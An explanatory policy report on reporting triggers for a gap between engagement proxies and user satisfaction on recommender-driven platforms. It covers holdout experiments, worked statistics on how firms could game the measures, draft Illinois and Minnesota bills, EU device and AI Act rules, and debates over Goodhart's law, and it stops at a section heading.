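# How regulated firms can game reporting triggers based on a gap between proxy and outcome

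## What a divergence trigger measures and when it fires

A divergence trigger is a reporting rule for firms whose products run on automated systems that optimize a proxy, a number that stands in for an outcome. The firm must notify a regulator when the proxy rises while the outcome gets worse. Social media feeds are the usual example. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, ranks posts largely by how likely the user is to click on them, watch them or reply to them, and a successful change to the ranking makes people spend more time in the app. If those people also become less satisfied with the app, the firm must report the divergence. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) proposed a forerunner, a "do no harm" standard on measures of population health that product teams would have to meet alongside their growth targets. Draft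 laws now contain parts of such a rule, though no divergence trigger for recommender or AI systems appears to be in force.

The firm usually measures both the proxy and the outcome itself. It also decides which users to compare and when the comparison starts, so it can keep the trigger from firing without making its users better off. How it can do this depends on how platforms measure the effect of a product change.

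### Proxy metrics, outcome measures and experiments

A system's proxy metric is the quantity that engineers build or tune it to raise, such as clicks or time spent. Industry researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a short-run number that may be informative about the long run. The outcome measure is the quantity someone uses to judge whether people are better or worse off, such as scores on a satisfaction survey. Firms tune to the proxy because every visit produces data on it, while few users ever answer a survey.

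The proxy and the outcome can diverge. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 company note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which Twitter users looked at tweets from their own engagement-ranked timelines and said whether they wanted to see more of that type. Their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

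Platforms run A/B tests to find out what a change to their product does. They randomly split users into two groups and give only one the new version. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change. Lawfare's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results*, written by people who have worked on hundreds of these tests, describes teams weighing benefits such as less bullying against drawbacks such as users logging on 0.18% less. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

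Two weeks is often too short to see harm that builds slowly, because users change their behaviour in response to a product after it launches (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*). The clearest measurement comes from the internet radio service Pandora, which randomly gave listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The heaviest group was assigned more than twice as many ads as the lightest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found in data on almost 35 million listeners that listening was three times as sensitive to the ad load as a one-month test would have indicated. People need time to notice a few extra ads an hour, and listening habits fade slowly.

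Averages taken over active users can also miss the users who leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) illustrates how clicks per active user may rise in a short test while total engagement falls because so many users leave. Occasionally an effect reverses over time. Facebook once removed several content-quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month that group was more active than other users on most measures, with impressions (posts shown on screen) up about 0.4%, but after two years it was less active.

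Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts at a workshop, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. They also cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision made at two weeks would have matched the one made at two months 95% of the time. This is decent evidence that firms can manage their business on short tests. It is less relevant to a divergence trigger, because the trigger compares two different quantities, while the Netflix analysis compared early and late readings from the same tests. Pandora's and Facebook's effects also took much longer than two months to emerge.

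To measure slow effects, and the combined effect of everything a platform ships in a year, firms keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not receive product changes and serve as the comparison. All other users, the production group, receive the changes as they ship. The product version that the holdout group keeps is the frozen baseline. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new one each year. Platforms already run similar comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms set team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout, and that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare recent ranking changes with a six-month holdout. The survey found no difference in general well-being.

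### Two holdouts that ran for years

In 2013 Facebook began withholding newsfeed ads from a random 0.5% of its users. It uses each new account's user ID to assign the account permanently to a group, so new users keep joining both groups. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this holdout to study whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research.

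Researchers offered each of 53,083 respondents in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. A random few of those who accepted received a real offer, and Meta paid them if they stayed off, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. From the refusals, the researchers estimated the sum at which half of users would say no. This was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not.

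The proxy metric, time spent, moved by nearly a tenth, while the outcome measure did not detectably change. A regulator who took time spent as a sign of benefit would have concluded that ads make people markedly worse off. However, even with 53,083 respondents, the study could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 or more (10% of the median valuation), because one person's yes or no to a single offer reveals little about how much that person would accept.

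When Twitter introduced personalised ranking of its home timeline in 2016, it held out a random 1% of accounts worldwide, which continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Another 4% served as a sample of the users who received the ranked timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups in 2020, when the holdout contained nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to measure how much ranking increased the reach of legislators' tweets. In six of seven countries, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada the boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The pattern held for parties as a whole but not for individual politicians.

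The study had no satisfaction survey, so its data alone could not have been used for a divergence trigger. The experiment also had two problems that a trigger could share. Holdout users still saw posts that people with ranked timelines had shared, and Huszár and colleagues expect that this leakage made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Twitter used what it learned from the experiment to improve the ranking, so what was being tested kept changing.

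Both cases show that a large platform can withhold part of its product from randomly chosen users for years, in groups large enough to study. Neither platform froze its whole product, though. Facebook withheld only ads, and Twitter withheld only the ranking on one screen, so its holdout users still received personalised search results and notifications. A trigger meant to detect the combined effect of a year's changes needs a group whose feed stays almost entirely unchanged, which is harder to engineer but would not have to last as long.

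### The rule, with numbers

A divergence trigger takes four inputs. The proxy effect is the difference in the proxy metric between the production group and the holdout group, and the outcome effect is the same difference in the outcome measure. The other two are the comparison group itself and the measurement window, the period whose data count. A simple version of the rule obliges the firm to report if, over the window, both of these conditions hold:

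- time spent is at least 2% higher in the production group than in the holdout group;
- measured satisfaction is at least 1 point lower in the production group, on a scale of 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

Take an invented platform that freezes a holdout group and ships changes to everyone else for a year. At the end, production users spend 4% more time in the app. Their true average satisfaction is 1.5 points lower. Individual answers vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and 20,000 users answer the survey in each group. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error from surveying a sample, is then

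25 × √(1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 0.25 points.

The time-spent condition holds comfortably, since the platform logs this figure for every user and sampling error is small. On satisfaction, the confidence interval reaches 1.96 × 0.25, or about 0.49 points, to either side of the measured difference. Any measured drop of a full point therefore excludes zero automatically, and the 1-point threshold decides the matter. Measured drops scatter around the true 1.5 in a bell curve, and the threshold lies two standard errors below the centre, so the rule fires about 98% of the time. With no true drop at all, it would fire about three times in 100,000. (Below roughly 4,800 answers per group the interval becomes the stricter test.)

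The 1.5-point drop in this example is generous. It equals 0.06 standard deviations, while Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 over one to six months. Satisfaction with the platform itself is also hard to move. A year of changes may add up to more than any one of them, but a true drop of 1 point, or 0.04 standard deviations, would trigger the rule only half the time, even if the firm reported every number honestly.

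By the same arithmetic, a firm that takes only half a point off the measured drop lowers the chance of a report from 98% to 50%. Taking off a full point lowers it to about 2%, even though users are as dissatisfied as before. The firm could manipulate any of the four inputs.

| Input | In the example | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy effect | Time spent up 4%, threshold 2% | Tune the feed to some other quantity, so that time spent rises less |
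| Outcome effect | Satisfaction down 1.5 points, threshold 1 point | Pick a question or a set of respondents that registers a smaller drop |
| Comparison group | A frozen holdout, 20,000 answers in each group | Let changes reach the holdout, make its experience worse, or shrink it |
| Measurement window | One year from the frozen baseline | Ship the harmful changes before the window opens or after it closes |

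### Gaming, fraud and honest changes

Gaming means lowering the measured divergence without lowering the real one, whether or not the firm breaks a rule. Fraud is the narrower case in which the firm states something false, for instance by deleting unfavorable answers before it computes the average. Moehring and colleagues propose a related disclosure, of the metrics by which platforms judge their product teams, and point out that a firm could easily keep one set of metrics for its own use and publish another. Outsiders would have nothing to check the published set against, but an auditor with access to the records can expose the fraud. If a firm instead games the measure by choosing a survey question on which nobody's answer changes, the auditor will find that every figure is correct.

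Some changes reduce the measured gap even though nobody intended them to. The models that rank a holdout group's feed need regular retraining. If engineers neglect them, the holdout group gets an artificially poor feed, and the production group looks better by comparison. Suppose the neglect lowers the holdout group's satisfaction by 0.7 points. The expected gap then shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.8, and the rule fires about 21% of the time. The data would be identical if the firm had neglected the models on purpose.

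Safety changes raise a similar problem. Moehring and colleagues would let a platform give the holdout group any change aimed specifically at preventing direct and immediate harm, such as the worsening of an eating disorder, provided that the change does not increase engagement or revenue. Few people would want to withhold such a change for a year. But a firm could also use the exemption to give the group an ordinary ranking change labeled as a safety change, or could in good faith include a redesign that mixes the two purposes.

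A team can game a proxy even when no regulator is involved. A participant in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement at 7 days correlates with engagement at 60 days. The team then raises 7-day engagement by sending users a notification every seven days, which breaks the correlation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure used as a target to stop reflecting what people chose it to track. The team may sincerely believe that it has improved the product.

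A trigger can also fail to fire because the firm saw satisfaction falling and withdrew the change responsible, as it should. A regulator who knows only that no report arrived cannot tell this firm from one that neglected its holdout, gamed the survey or falsified the answers. To tell them apart, the regulator would need the individual survey responses and a list of the changes each group received, with their ship dates.

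## What draft laws and existing rules leave to the firm

None of the draft laws closest to a divergence trigger would routinely give a regulator those records. They require platforms to keep a holdout group and publish how it compares with everyone else, but they leave many important choices to the platform or to an official who has yet to write the rules. All of these drafts derive from a design that Moehring and colleagues published in March 2025 for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre founded by Georgetown University and the Knight Foundation.

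### The March 2025 design

Under the design, the platform starts a holdout experiment each year and runs it for at least 12 months. The holdout group keeps the product as it was on the day the experiment started, except for changes that prevent harm. The platform publishes aggregate results for the holdout and production groups, and a third party audits the experiment annually.

Moehring and colleagues also set a minimum for what the platform must measure. The platform would track retention, such as the share of each group that still uses the app daily after 1, 6 and 12 months. It would also survey or interview users about their experiences and measure broader harms or benefits, such as conflict or well-being. The platform would define these broader measures itself, preferably using methods that outside researchers have validated.

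The holdout group should match the user base in age, region and level of use, with extra members from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the 1% who use the product most. If the metrics usually move by a few percentage points in a year, the group should be large enough to detect a one-point change with high confidence. The platform would publish the group's size and explain how it chose the members.

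This specifies the comparison group fairly tightly but the timing more loosely, because the platform picks the start date and may retire each group after 12 months. Suppose satisfaction on the invented platform in the worked example falls by 0.8 points a year for three years. Each new group starts from a product that already includes the earlier losses, so each comparison reflects only that year's 0.8-point fall and has about a 21% chance of triggering the 1-point rule. There is then about a 49% chance that no report is triggered over the three years, despite a total fall of 2.4 points. If the platform kept one group for all three years, the comparison would almost certainly trigger the rule.

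### The bills and their status

The Knight-Georgetown Institute turned the design into statutory language in its *Better Feeds Model Bill* in November 2025. The institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* says state legislators can adopt the whole bill or individual provisions, but it does not guarantee that courts would uphold the result.

Senator Sue Rezin filed the full model in Illinois on 5 February 2026 as Senate Bill 3454, the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026). In March, Minnesota legislators introduced House File 3980 and its Senate companion, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026).

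None of these bills has become law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Assignments* list shows that the Illinois bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, along with dozens of others. It will lapse unless the Senate revives it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. In Minnesota, LegiScan's *MN HF3980* (2026) and track.mn's *SF4380* still showed both bills in committee in June. The two-year legislature's last regular session had ended by then, so supporters would have to reintroduce them in 2027.

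Both states did pass laws in 2026 that restrict particular features for young users. In Illinois, minors' feeds will generally contain only posts they search for or posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, according to KBSI's *Illinois law restricts addictive social media features for children*. The governor signed the law on 31 July, and it takes effect in 2028. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* bans infinite scrolling, autoplaying video and personalised feeds on the accounts of children aged 15 or younger. An inspector can check whether a feed is chronological without running a survey, so these rules don't require choosing an outcome measure, but they also provide no information about whether users are better off.

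### What the bills leave open

The Illinois and Minnesota bills copy the model bill's definitions and holdout clauses almost word for word, so they share its gaps.

Firms have the most freedom in choosing the outcome measure. The model bill defines long-term user value metrics as "the metrics a covered online platform uses to measure long-term user value". Users must have expressed that value through "high-value data", which excludes clicks, watch time and likes but includes survey answers, ratings, settings and search queries. Within these limits, a platform may choose whichever survey question its users answer most favourably.

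The bills don't include the minimum list from March 2025, so a platform could leave out retention. That would matter if a change drove dissatisfied users away. If average satisfaction is 70 and the 3% of users who scored 30 leave, the average among the remaining users rises to about 71.2, even though none of them has become happier.

High-value data also includes predictions that the platform makes from survey data. Platforms have an honest reason to make these predictions, since a model can estimate how users who never answered would have responded. But the model needs information about those users, and the only information the platform has for all of them is their behaviour. If heavier users reported higher satisfaction in the survey, the model will predict higher satisfaction for anyone whose use goes up, including people who just find the new feed harder to stop using. The published outcome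 could then rise with time spent while real satisfaction fell, even though the platform had followed the definition exactly.

A separate clause makes the problem worse by requiring that a feed using personal data maximize, by default, one or more of the platform's value metrics. The clause is meant to move platforms away from maximizing engagement, but the metrics the system is tuned to raise would then also be the evidence that it benefits people. The outcome measure would become a proxy, with no independent measure to check it against.

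The holdout disclosure covers only the value metrics, not engagement. The public might learn from the separate yearly disclosure of product-team metrics that a team's goal is to increase time spent, but not how much more time the production group spends than the holdout group.

Platforms would also publish the weights in their ranking formulas, the numbers that determine how much each signal counts, sorted into four groups by importance. Moehring and colleagues show how a platform could manipulate this disclosure. If it measures predicted viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, it can divide the weight by 60, which makes viewing time appear to matter far less but produces exactly the same feed. They propose multiplying each weight by its signal's standard deviation, which cancels the change of units. The bills refer to each weight's "relative importance", which arguably requires a correction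 like this, but they give no formula.

The bills also protect the holdout group less than the original March 2025 design, which froze the group's whole experience of the platform. They exempt the group only from changes to the design of a recommender system. A firm could give both groups a redesigned reply button or a new video player at the same time, and comparing the groups would not show its effect. The bills also omit the frozen snapshot, the new group each year and any standard of size or representativeness.

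A single state may have too few users for a large enough holdout. The bills define a user as someone located in the state, so, read literally, they would have the platform draw its holdout from that state alone. If 2% of people answer a survey, a platform needs to invite a million holdout users to collect 20,000 answers, and Minnesota has fewer than six million residents.

A holdout must last at least 12 months and the platform must publish results annually, but the bills do not specify what period the published averages must cover. If satisfaction in the worked example declines steadily over the year, the gap reaches 1.5 points at the end but averages 0.75 points. With the same number of survey answers, the 1-point rule would be triggered 98% of the time if applied to the final reading and about 16% of the time if applied to the yearly average.

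State officials could close many of these gaps by writing rules. The bills direct the attorney general in Illinois and the commissioner of commerce in Minnesota to write rules on how platforms construct holdout groups and what they disclose. The officials could use those rules to restore the frozen snapshot and the size standard. They may not be able to specify the outcome measure, because the definition ties it to whatever the platform uses.

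The Illinois bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have until 1 January 2028 to adopt the holdout rules, so for up to a year platforms might design their own holdouts. The Minnesota bill gives the commissioner no deadline.

The official may also exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm. In the March 2025 design, the exemption depended on a change's objective. In the bills, it instead covers a change that "serves to" reduce or prevent harm without increasing engagement or revenue, which sounds more like a test of the change's effect. Yet a platform can hardly know that effect before releasing the change, and the bills name nobody to decide whether a change qualifies.

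Each platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor full access. The bills do not require anyone to publish the auditor's report or send it to the regulator.

### What a trigger would add

A platform could comply with the holdout provisions while its users became less satisfied every year. It would break the law if it failed to keep the holdout, publish the figures or obtain the audit, and in Minnesota this could cost it at least $5,000 per user per violation. Publishing an unfavourable figure would carry no penalty and require nobody to act. Moehring and colleagues expect publicity to motivate platforms to improve, because they will want to show that a year of changes has made people more satisfied.

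To turn these bills into a divergence trigger, a legislature would have to add the proxy effect, measured in the same two groups over the same period. It would also have to specify how large and how statistically certain a gap must be, who must receive the report and by when. (Publication alone has the advantage that there is no threshold for a firm to stay just below.)

Readers of the published figures would also need the sample sizes, which the bills leave to the official's rules. Suppose a platform publishes satisfaction scores of 72.7 for the holdout group and 71.2 for the production group. With 20,000 answers in each group and the spread of answers assumed earlier, the gap is six standard errors and is plainly real. With 500 answers in each group, it is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

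Section 325M.33 of Minnesota's statutes, amended in 2026, already imposes a publication duty that comes closer to measuring divergence. Social media platforms must describe every product experiment they have run on 1,000 or more users. They must also publish how each version affected how much users viewed or engaged with content that users call high or low quality, content that does or does not match users' stated preferences, and content that violates the platform's policies. If a change increased viewing mainly of posts that users call low quality, the published results should show it.

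The duty has no threshold and no minimum experiment length, and it does not require platforms to add up the effects of many changes. If a platform ships a change without testing it, it has nothing to publish. A platform could also keep its tests below 1,000 users, but it would learn very little from them. Even if each group had 500 people and all of them answered a satisfaction survey, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

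### Trend reporting for medical devices

Since May 2021, Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) has required medical device manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, such as skin rashes from an adhesive patch. Like a divergence trigger, this duty depends on a pattern in the firm's own data and does not require any single serious event.

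Article 88 leaves almost every part of the reporting decision to the manufacturer. The manufacturer measures the increase against the "foreseeable frequency or severity" in its own technical documentation, and specifies the statistical method and observation period in its own surveillance plan. Even a statistically significant increase is reportable only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer makes that judgment first, and Article 88 sets no deadline for it.

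The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member states' representatives, drafted guidance on the article in September 2025. Under its *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), manufacturers would choose the statistical techniques that best suit their data and set their own thresholds. They would file a first report only after a preliminary analysis, covering any information on the root cause and whether the risk is unacceptable.

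An invented case shows how much these choices can matter. Of 10,000 people who use an adhesive patch in a year, 130 develop a rash. If the documentation gives a foreseeable rate of 1%, the manufacturer should expect 100 cases, give or take about 10, so 130 is a clear increase. If it gives 1.3%, 130 is the expected number. The manufacturer could also keep the 1% rate and test each quarter separately. It would then expect 25 cases a quarter, give or take 5, and see 32 or 33. None of the four quarters would show a significant increase at the usual 95% level.

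The baseline can also move. When an unforeseen side effect appears, MDCG would have the manufacturer analyse it, add it and its frequency to the documentation, and treat it as expected from then on. A new harm could therefore enter the baseline at whatever rate the manufacturer first observed. A platform would similarly move its baseline if it updated its holdout group's feed halfway through the year, and freezing the baseline is meant to prevent this.

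Manufacturers must record their choices in advance, and a trend report must include the threshold, the method and the observation period. An authority can therefore check whether a firm departed from its plan. It can also assess the report independently and order the manufacturer to act. A trend that a manufacturer decides not to report is harder to deal with, because Article 88 lets authorities assess only the reports they have received. They would have to find the unreported trend through their general powers of inspection.

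There appears to be no public count of the trend reports manufacturers have filed. Manufacturers submit these reports to national authorities until EUDAMED, the EU's central database for medical devices, is fully functional. Without a count, it is impossible to tell whether reportable trends are rare or whether manufacturers seldom find that their own data meet the test.

### Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

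Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that they write themselves. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

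A provider would have to report a gap between time spent and satisfaction only if it led to an incident of this kind. The gap might appear in the Article 72 monitoring data, but only if the provider had chosen to measure both. Neither article would cover most social media feeds anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ranking posts.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules they depend on. Those rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

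### Who decides each input

| Text | Proxy effect | Outcome effect | Comparison group | Measurement window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moehring and colleagues | Platform; no engagement comparison required | Platform, above a minimum of retention, surveys and harm or benefit measures | Design sets a frozen snapshot and standards for membership; platform selects users | Design sets 12 months or more and a new group yearly; platform picks the start |
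| Model bill | Platform; it discloses team metrics but no comparison | Platform | Attorney general or state agency, by rule | Bill sets at least 12 months; platform picks the start |
| Illinois SB3454 | As in the model bill | Platform | Attorney general, by January 2028; platform until then | As in the model bill |
| Minnesota SF 4380 and HF 3980 | As in the model bill | Platform | Commissioner of commerce, with no deadline | As in the model bill |
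| Minnesota section 325M.33 | Statute: viewing or engagement | Statute names the types of content; platform collects users' views of it | Platform, through the design of each experiment | Platform |
| Article 88, medical devices | None | Statute names the events; manufacturer sets method and threshold | Manufacturer, through its documented baseline | Manufacturer |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | None | Statute defines serious incidents; provider plans the monitoring | None | None; statute sets a reporting deadline |

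## The main positions on whether such a trigger can work

Hardly anyone has argued about a divergence trigger itself, but people have argued for years about its parts: long holdouts, published outcome measures, outside access to experiments, and compelled disclosure. Those arguments have produced four positions, each of which implies a view on whether anyone could trust a trigger. The groups holding these positions overlap. Luke Thorburn and Jonathan Stray, who want outsiders to be able to start experiments on platforms, also belong to the Knight-Georgetown working group that wants platforms to run their own. Arvind Narayanan, another member of that group, co-wrote a critique of experiments on individual users.

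### Mandate holdouts and audit them

A ranking change that makes people more satisfied over a year may reduce the time they spend in the app in the first weeks. It then looks like a failure on a short test, and a team whose pay depends on quarterly targets has good reason to drop it. Moehring and colleagues, who make up the Knight-Georgetown group, want to change that incentive with an annual published comparison against a holdout group, which would give the team a measure on which the same change looks like a success. The firm would not have to reveal which changes it made, and no regulator would have to judge individual features. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill includes a similar expectation as a legislative finding that platforms required to disclose how they evaluate their product teams will choose criteria closer to what users value.

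The group does not assume that firms will act in good faith, so it proposes an audit to deal with a neglected or manipulated holdout, or a second, private set of team metrics. The auditor would examine the ranking systems that both user groups actually received and compare the make-up of the holdout with that of the whole user base.

Regulators could also check a platform's figures without using its data by surveying the users of several platforms themselves, as regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already do. If a platform's published satisfaction rose every year while an independent survey of its users showed a decline, an auditor would know to examine the discrepancy. But such a survey has no holdout group, so it could not establish that the platform's own changes caused the decline.

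This case rests on experience of how technology firms set goals, and no jurisdiction has tested it. Facebook and Twitter chose to share the results of their long holdouts, but their choice does not show how a firm behaves when it must publish a result it dislikes. The older evidence on that question, from public services, is less encouraging.

### A published measure will be gamed

In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests. Scores may be a fair guide to what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but they become less useful once they are the goal and teachers teach to the test.

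In a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second in their degree, the less anyone can learn from that grade about a particular student, even if nobody cheats.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's 2006 paper *What's Measured Is What Matters* describes a detailed case. Each year from 2001 to 2005, the government rated every National Health Service trust in England (a body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service) from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few published targets, many of them for waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs.

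Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. But Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming:

- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. They also disagreed about when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.
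- Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured their waiting times.
- Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

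Each of these has a plausible counterpart on a platform. A firm could adjust its survey until the measured drop in satisfaction is 0.9 points instead of 1.1, make the holdout group's experience worse, improve the app during survey weeks, or neglect an outcome that nobody surveys. Bevan and Hood also describe a ratchet effect, in which managers hold back improvements because this year's result becomes next year's target. A trigger with a frozen baseline is less exposed to this effect because the baseline does not move when the firm does well.

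Bevan and Hood thought that the results of targets depend on the mix of organisations a regulator faces. Some disclose their own failures, some try honestly but keep quiet about them, some share the regulator's aims but game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity, and a few reject the aims and falsify data. Bevan and Hood did not dismiss targets as useless, but recommended better audits of the data and some uncertainty about exactly what the government would measure. Without such audits, they could not tell how much of the improvement in waiting times was real.

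The comparison with hospitals probably overstates the danger in one respect, because star ratings decided careers, while a trigger only obliges the firm to send a report. By Campbell's reasoning, pressure on a measure grows with its consequences, so a trigger with mild consequences should attract less gaming. But it would also give the firm less reason to improve the feed.

### Take the measurement out of the firm's hands

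A firm that never asks its users whether they are satisfied has no gap between proxy and outcome to report. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, see this as a general problem with compelled disclosure. If a law makes firms publish their experimental results, firms may stop testing how their products affect society. They therefore argue that people outside the platforms should have at least some of the power to start experiments.

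Supporters of outside access argue that researchers need the platform itself because the substitutes are poor. Researchers can build a mock social network, but it lacks the network of users that shapes behaviour on a real one. A browser extension can reorder a real feed, but not inside a mobile app, and by some estimates apps account for more than 80% of social media use. Platforms sometimes run experiments with academics, but the platforms decide which ones to allow.

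Thorburn and colleagues sketch a law under which a scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation would choose among experiments proposed by outside researchers. Platform employees would help run the experiments, and public funders, the platforms or both would pay for them. In Europe, they see a possible opening in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 37 requires annual independent audits of the largest platforms, and the accompanying rules define an auditor's "tests" to include experiments. Article 40 lets outside researchers request data, but Thorburn and colleagues doubted that this covers data that would exist only if the platform ran a new experiment.

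Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, asked the European Commission to close that gap while it was drafting the rules for Article 40. They argue that platforms have the technical means to test for harm but little incentive to do so, or to publish what they find, because their revenue comes from advertising. As an example, they cite a 2021 test in which Instagram hid the like counts on posts and users' scores for negative social comparison fell by 2%.

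Knott and colleagues take medical trials as their model. Researchers with no commercial interest in the outcome would compete for a limited number of tests, register them publicly and publish the results. Each test would begin in a simulation without real users, if the platform has one, then go to the company's own evaluators, and only then to members of the public who had explicitly agreed to take part. Knott and colleagues add that auditors cannot fill this role alone because they have to follow methods that researchers have already established.

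Outside experiments would stop the firm from choosing the question and, to some extent, the timing. But a divergence trigger needs continuous measurement of everything the platform ships, while a scientific panel would approve only a few tests, each on a particular question. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so a harm that falls mainly on people who would never sign up could go unnoticed. Platform engineers would also still assign users to groups and extract the data.

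The practitioners writing in Lawfare propose something in between. Firms would still run their own experiments, but they would have to record which changes they tested, how each metric moved and how the results affected their decisions. The law could require some metrics, such as bullying, in every record. Approved researchers or regulators would see the records first, and the public would see them once the results were too old to help competitors. Firms would have less freedom to avoid measuring, though they would still choose what to test.

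### Mandated measurement is costly and misfires

No industry filing against the holdout bills appears to be public, so the industry's arguments have to come from trade groups' statements about related laws. The main one is Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act of 2024, which created the duty to publish product experiments.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed an early version of that law. CCIA (2024) testified to legislators that the required disclosures could expose sensitive business information and give "bad actors a playbook" for evading platforms' policies. It added that firms might have to collect more information about users while privacy laws push them to collect less. A satisfaction survey large enough for a trigger would require firms to collect at least a little more.

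After the law passed, the trade association NetChoice (2025), whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued to block it. NetChoice argues that the law takes trade secrets without compensation and demands data from users worldwide. The holdout bills count only users in the state, which avoids the complaint about worldwide data but leaves them with small samples.

The trade-secret argument is stronger against some disclosures than others. A competitor could learn something from ranking weights or a description of a failed experiment, but little from two average satisfaction scores. Knott and colleagues similarly point out that outside experiments measure what an algorithm does to users without revealing its code.

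Moehring and colleagues, who support holdouts, acknowledge that long experiments require investment over time and that firms take a risk by continuing one whose early results look bad. Holdouts also withhold improvements from the users in them. If the invented platform's changes made people 1.5 points more satisfied instead of less, a million users in the holdout would go without that gain for a year. The exemption for changes that prevent immediate harm would not cover most improvements.

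Firms also change their metrics for good reasons. Facebook once ranked posts in its feed using a score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave weight to posts that people reshared. According to Lawfare, the company later lowered that weight and removed it for political content, which measurably reduced bullying and misinformation. If a trigger had named this score as the proxy metric, a beneficial correction would have looked like an attempt to redefine the proxy.

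A trigger could misfire even if the firm measures honestly and the measures are stable. Suppose a new video player raises time spent by 4% and leaves satisfaction unchanged. In the same year, a tedious identity check that stops scammers lowers satisfaction by 1.5 points and leaves time spent unchanged. The rule compares totals, so it would fire, although the firm never traded satisfaction for attention. The report would be accurate, but readers would naturally and wrongly conclude that the firm had made that trade.

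Industry groups also dispute the proposed safeguard. When Illinois considered mandatory audits for developers of the most advanced AI models, NetChoice (2026) objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits, while firms would face penalties of up to $3 million. Holdouts are much better understood than AI safety testing, but an auditor would still need a standard for deciding, for example, how often a firm must retrain the holdout's models.

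These groups represent the firms that would bear the costs, and the testimony and case summaries contain no figure for the burden of a holdout. Large platforms already keep holdouts for their own purposes. The added cost would come from freezing more of the product, enlarging the holdout group and surveying it, and would burden smaller platforms most.

### The First Amendment objection

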